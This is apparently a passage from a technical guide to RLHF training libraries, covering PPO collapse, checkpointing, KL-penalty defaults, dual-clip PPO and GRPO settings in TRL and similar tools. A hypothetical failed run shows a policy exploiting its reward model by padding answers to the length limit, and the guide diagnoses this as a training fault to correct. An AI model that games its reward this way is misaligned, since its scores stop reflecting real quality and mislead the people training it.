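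The restarted runs reached a much higher reward but tended to collapse again after 10 to 20 iterations. Lin and colleagues don't report restarting with the old value model, so it is unclear whether a fresh one helps. They also measured success by the reward model's score, so someone should still compare the responses from before and after the restart. Restarting can save a run that was nearly finished, but it doesn't remove the cause of the collapse.

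Recovery also requires frequent saves, and TRL's default of one every 500 steps is far too infrequent. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the weights take up about 6 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, and the optimiser's state can add 36 more. A sensible compromise is therefore to keep full saves of the last ten iterations and only the weights from every fiftieth. A full save should also include the value model, both optimisers, the position in the prompt list and, if the script adjusts it, the current β.

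### A run that failed

In a hypothetical run, a team uses TRL's PPO trainer to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about bicycle repair and limits responses to 256 tokens.

| Batch | Average score | KL (nats) | Average tokens | Responses with an end token | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 150 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 5 | 160 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 11 | 195 | 90% | 0.3 |
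| 118 | 1.7 | 20 | 232 | 62% | 0.9 |
| 121 | −0.9 | 38 | 28 | 99% | 2.6 |

At batch 121 the score drops and the responses shrink to fragments. The team first blames the learning rate because the collapse took only three batches, but the share of responses that finish with an end token had been falling since batch 40. The team then scores the finished and unfinished responses saved from batch 118 separately. The finished ones average 1.4 and the unfinished ones 2.3.

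The reward model had learned to score detailed answers higher, and its training data included no answers that were cut off, so the policy learned to write until it reached the length limit. Hugging Face recommends a penalty for answers without an end token, but the trainer applies none unless the user sets one, and the team had not set one.

Going back three iterations would not help, because 38% of the responses already ran to the limit at batch 118 and the reward for doing so would be the same. The team therefore returns to batch 40. It subtracts 2 points for a missing end token, because subtracting 1 would leave unfinished responses at 1.3, almost level with finished ones. It also starts a fresh value model, since the old one had learned to predict the old rewards. Then it runs a second seed, because one successful run could be luck.

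If the share of finished responses stays close to 97% and the value loss still spikes around batch 120, the missing penalty was not the whole cause, and the learning rate is the next thing to test.

### What the open libraries offer

In 2023, trlX was unusual in supporting PPO for models of 70 billion parameters and more. It saved memory by letting the policy share frozen layers with the reference model. In a test on writing positive text, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers without lowering the highest reward. On harder tasks, freezing layers also reduced drift, sometimes so much that they could remove the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) does not include trlX in its comparison of nine current libraries.

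Hugging Face's *TRL* now lists its GRPO and RLOO trainers as stable and its PPO trainer as experimental. According to the package page, which lists releases up to version 1.12, experimental features may change or disappear in any release without notice, so a team using PPO should record the exact version it used. The PPO trainer does work, and in Hugging Face's test, GPT-4o mini preferred a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model.

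OpenRLHF and verl are built for larger runs, and both offer PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. Hugging Face, which develops TRL, rates it the easiest of the three to set up and says it can run on one processor. It says OpenRLHF needs Ray, a system for coordinating many machines, while verl needs the most infrastructure but has handled a model of 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face is comparing its own library with competitors, but its judgements fit the libraries' designs.

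Default values of the penalty coefficient β differ widely. TRL's PPO trainer uses 0.05, and OpenRLHF's example script for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 0.01. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a guide to nano-verl, which appears to be an offshoot of verl, gives 0.001 and allows β to be fixed or adaptive. A team that moved from TRL to nano-verl without setting β would weaken its penalty fiftyfold.

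The same guide describes dual-clip PPO, which limits the contribution of tokens with a negative advantage and a high probability ratio, the one case that ordinary clipping leaves unbounded. If a token has an advantage of −0.5 and its ratio has risen to 10, it contributes −5 to PPO's objective, enough to dominate a small batch. With the ratio limited to 3, it contributes −1.5 and no gradient. The drawback is that this term then no longer helps lower the token's probability.

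Hugging Face also plans to have TRL detect training problems automatically. Its March 2026 announcement includes example warnings for a high share of clipped updates, with advice to lower the learning rate, and for groups of responses whose rewards barely differ. The second warning describes the advantage signal as collapsed, but with GRPO's usual scaling, nearly equal scores from a reward model still produce full-sized advantages, so the signal would be mostly noise rather than absent.

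### GRPO's defaults with a learned reward model

TRL's GRPO trainer sets β to 0 by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* justifies this by citing several studies that found the KL term unnecessary, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. Those studies trained models on reasoning problems with automatically checked answers, but the default is still 0 when the user specifies a reward model instead of a checker.

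Someone who supplies a reward model but keeps the other defaults trains without the KL penalty that is still standard for learned rewards. The library loads a reference model and logs the KL divergence only if the penalty coefficient β is above zero, so the user can't tell from the logs how far the policy has drifted. The trainer also keeps GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, which has drawbacks when rewards are noisy.

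A safer configuration sets β above zero and changes `scale_rewards` to `"batch"`, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation across the whole batch. A β copied from a PPO script will have a different effect, because GRPO scales the rewards but not the penalty. If the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.025 in units of the original score.

Some other defaults are worth checking. The trainer leaves dropout on if the model's configuration includes it, and uses the end token for padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. When vLLM generates the text, the documentation says that truncated importance sampling is on, but the default mode, `sequence_mask`, drops any response whose overall probability ratio between the trainer and vLLM is above 3. This could discard a lot of data when responses are long, so a team should log how much is dropped.

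This trainer logs the KL estimate $k_3$, which is never negative, so a team that wants to detect a negative KL estimate has to log the average of $k_1$ separately.
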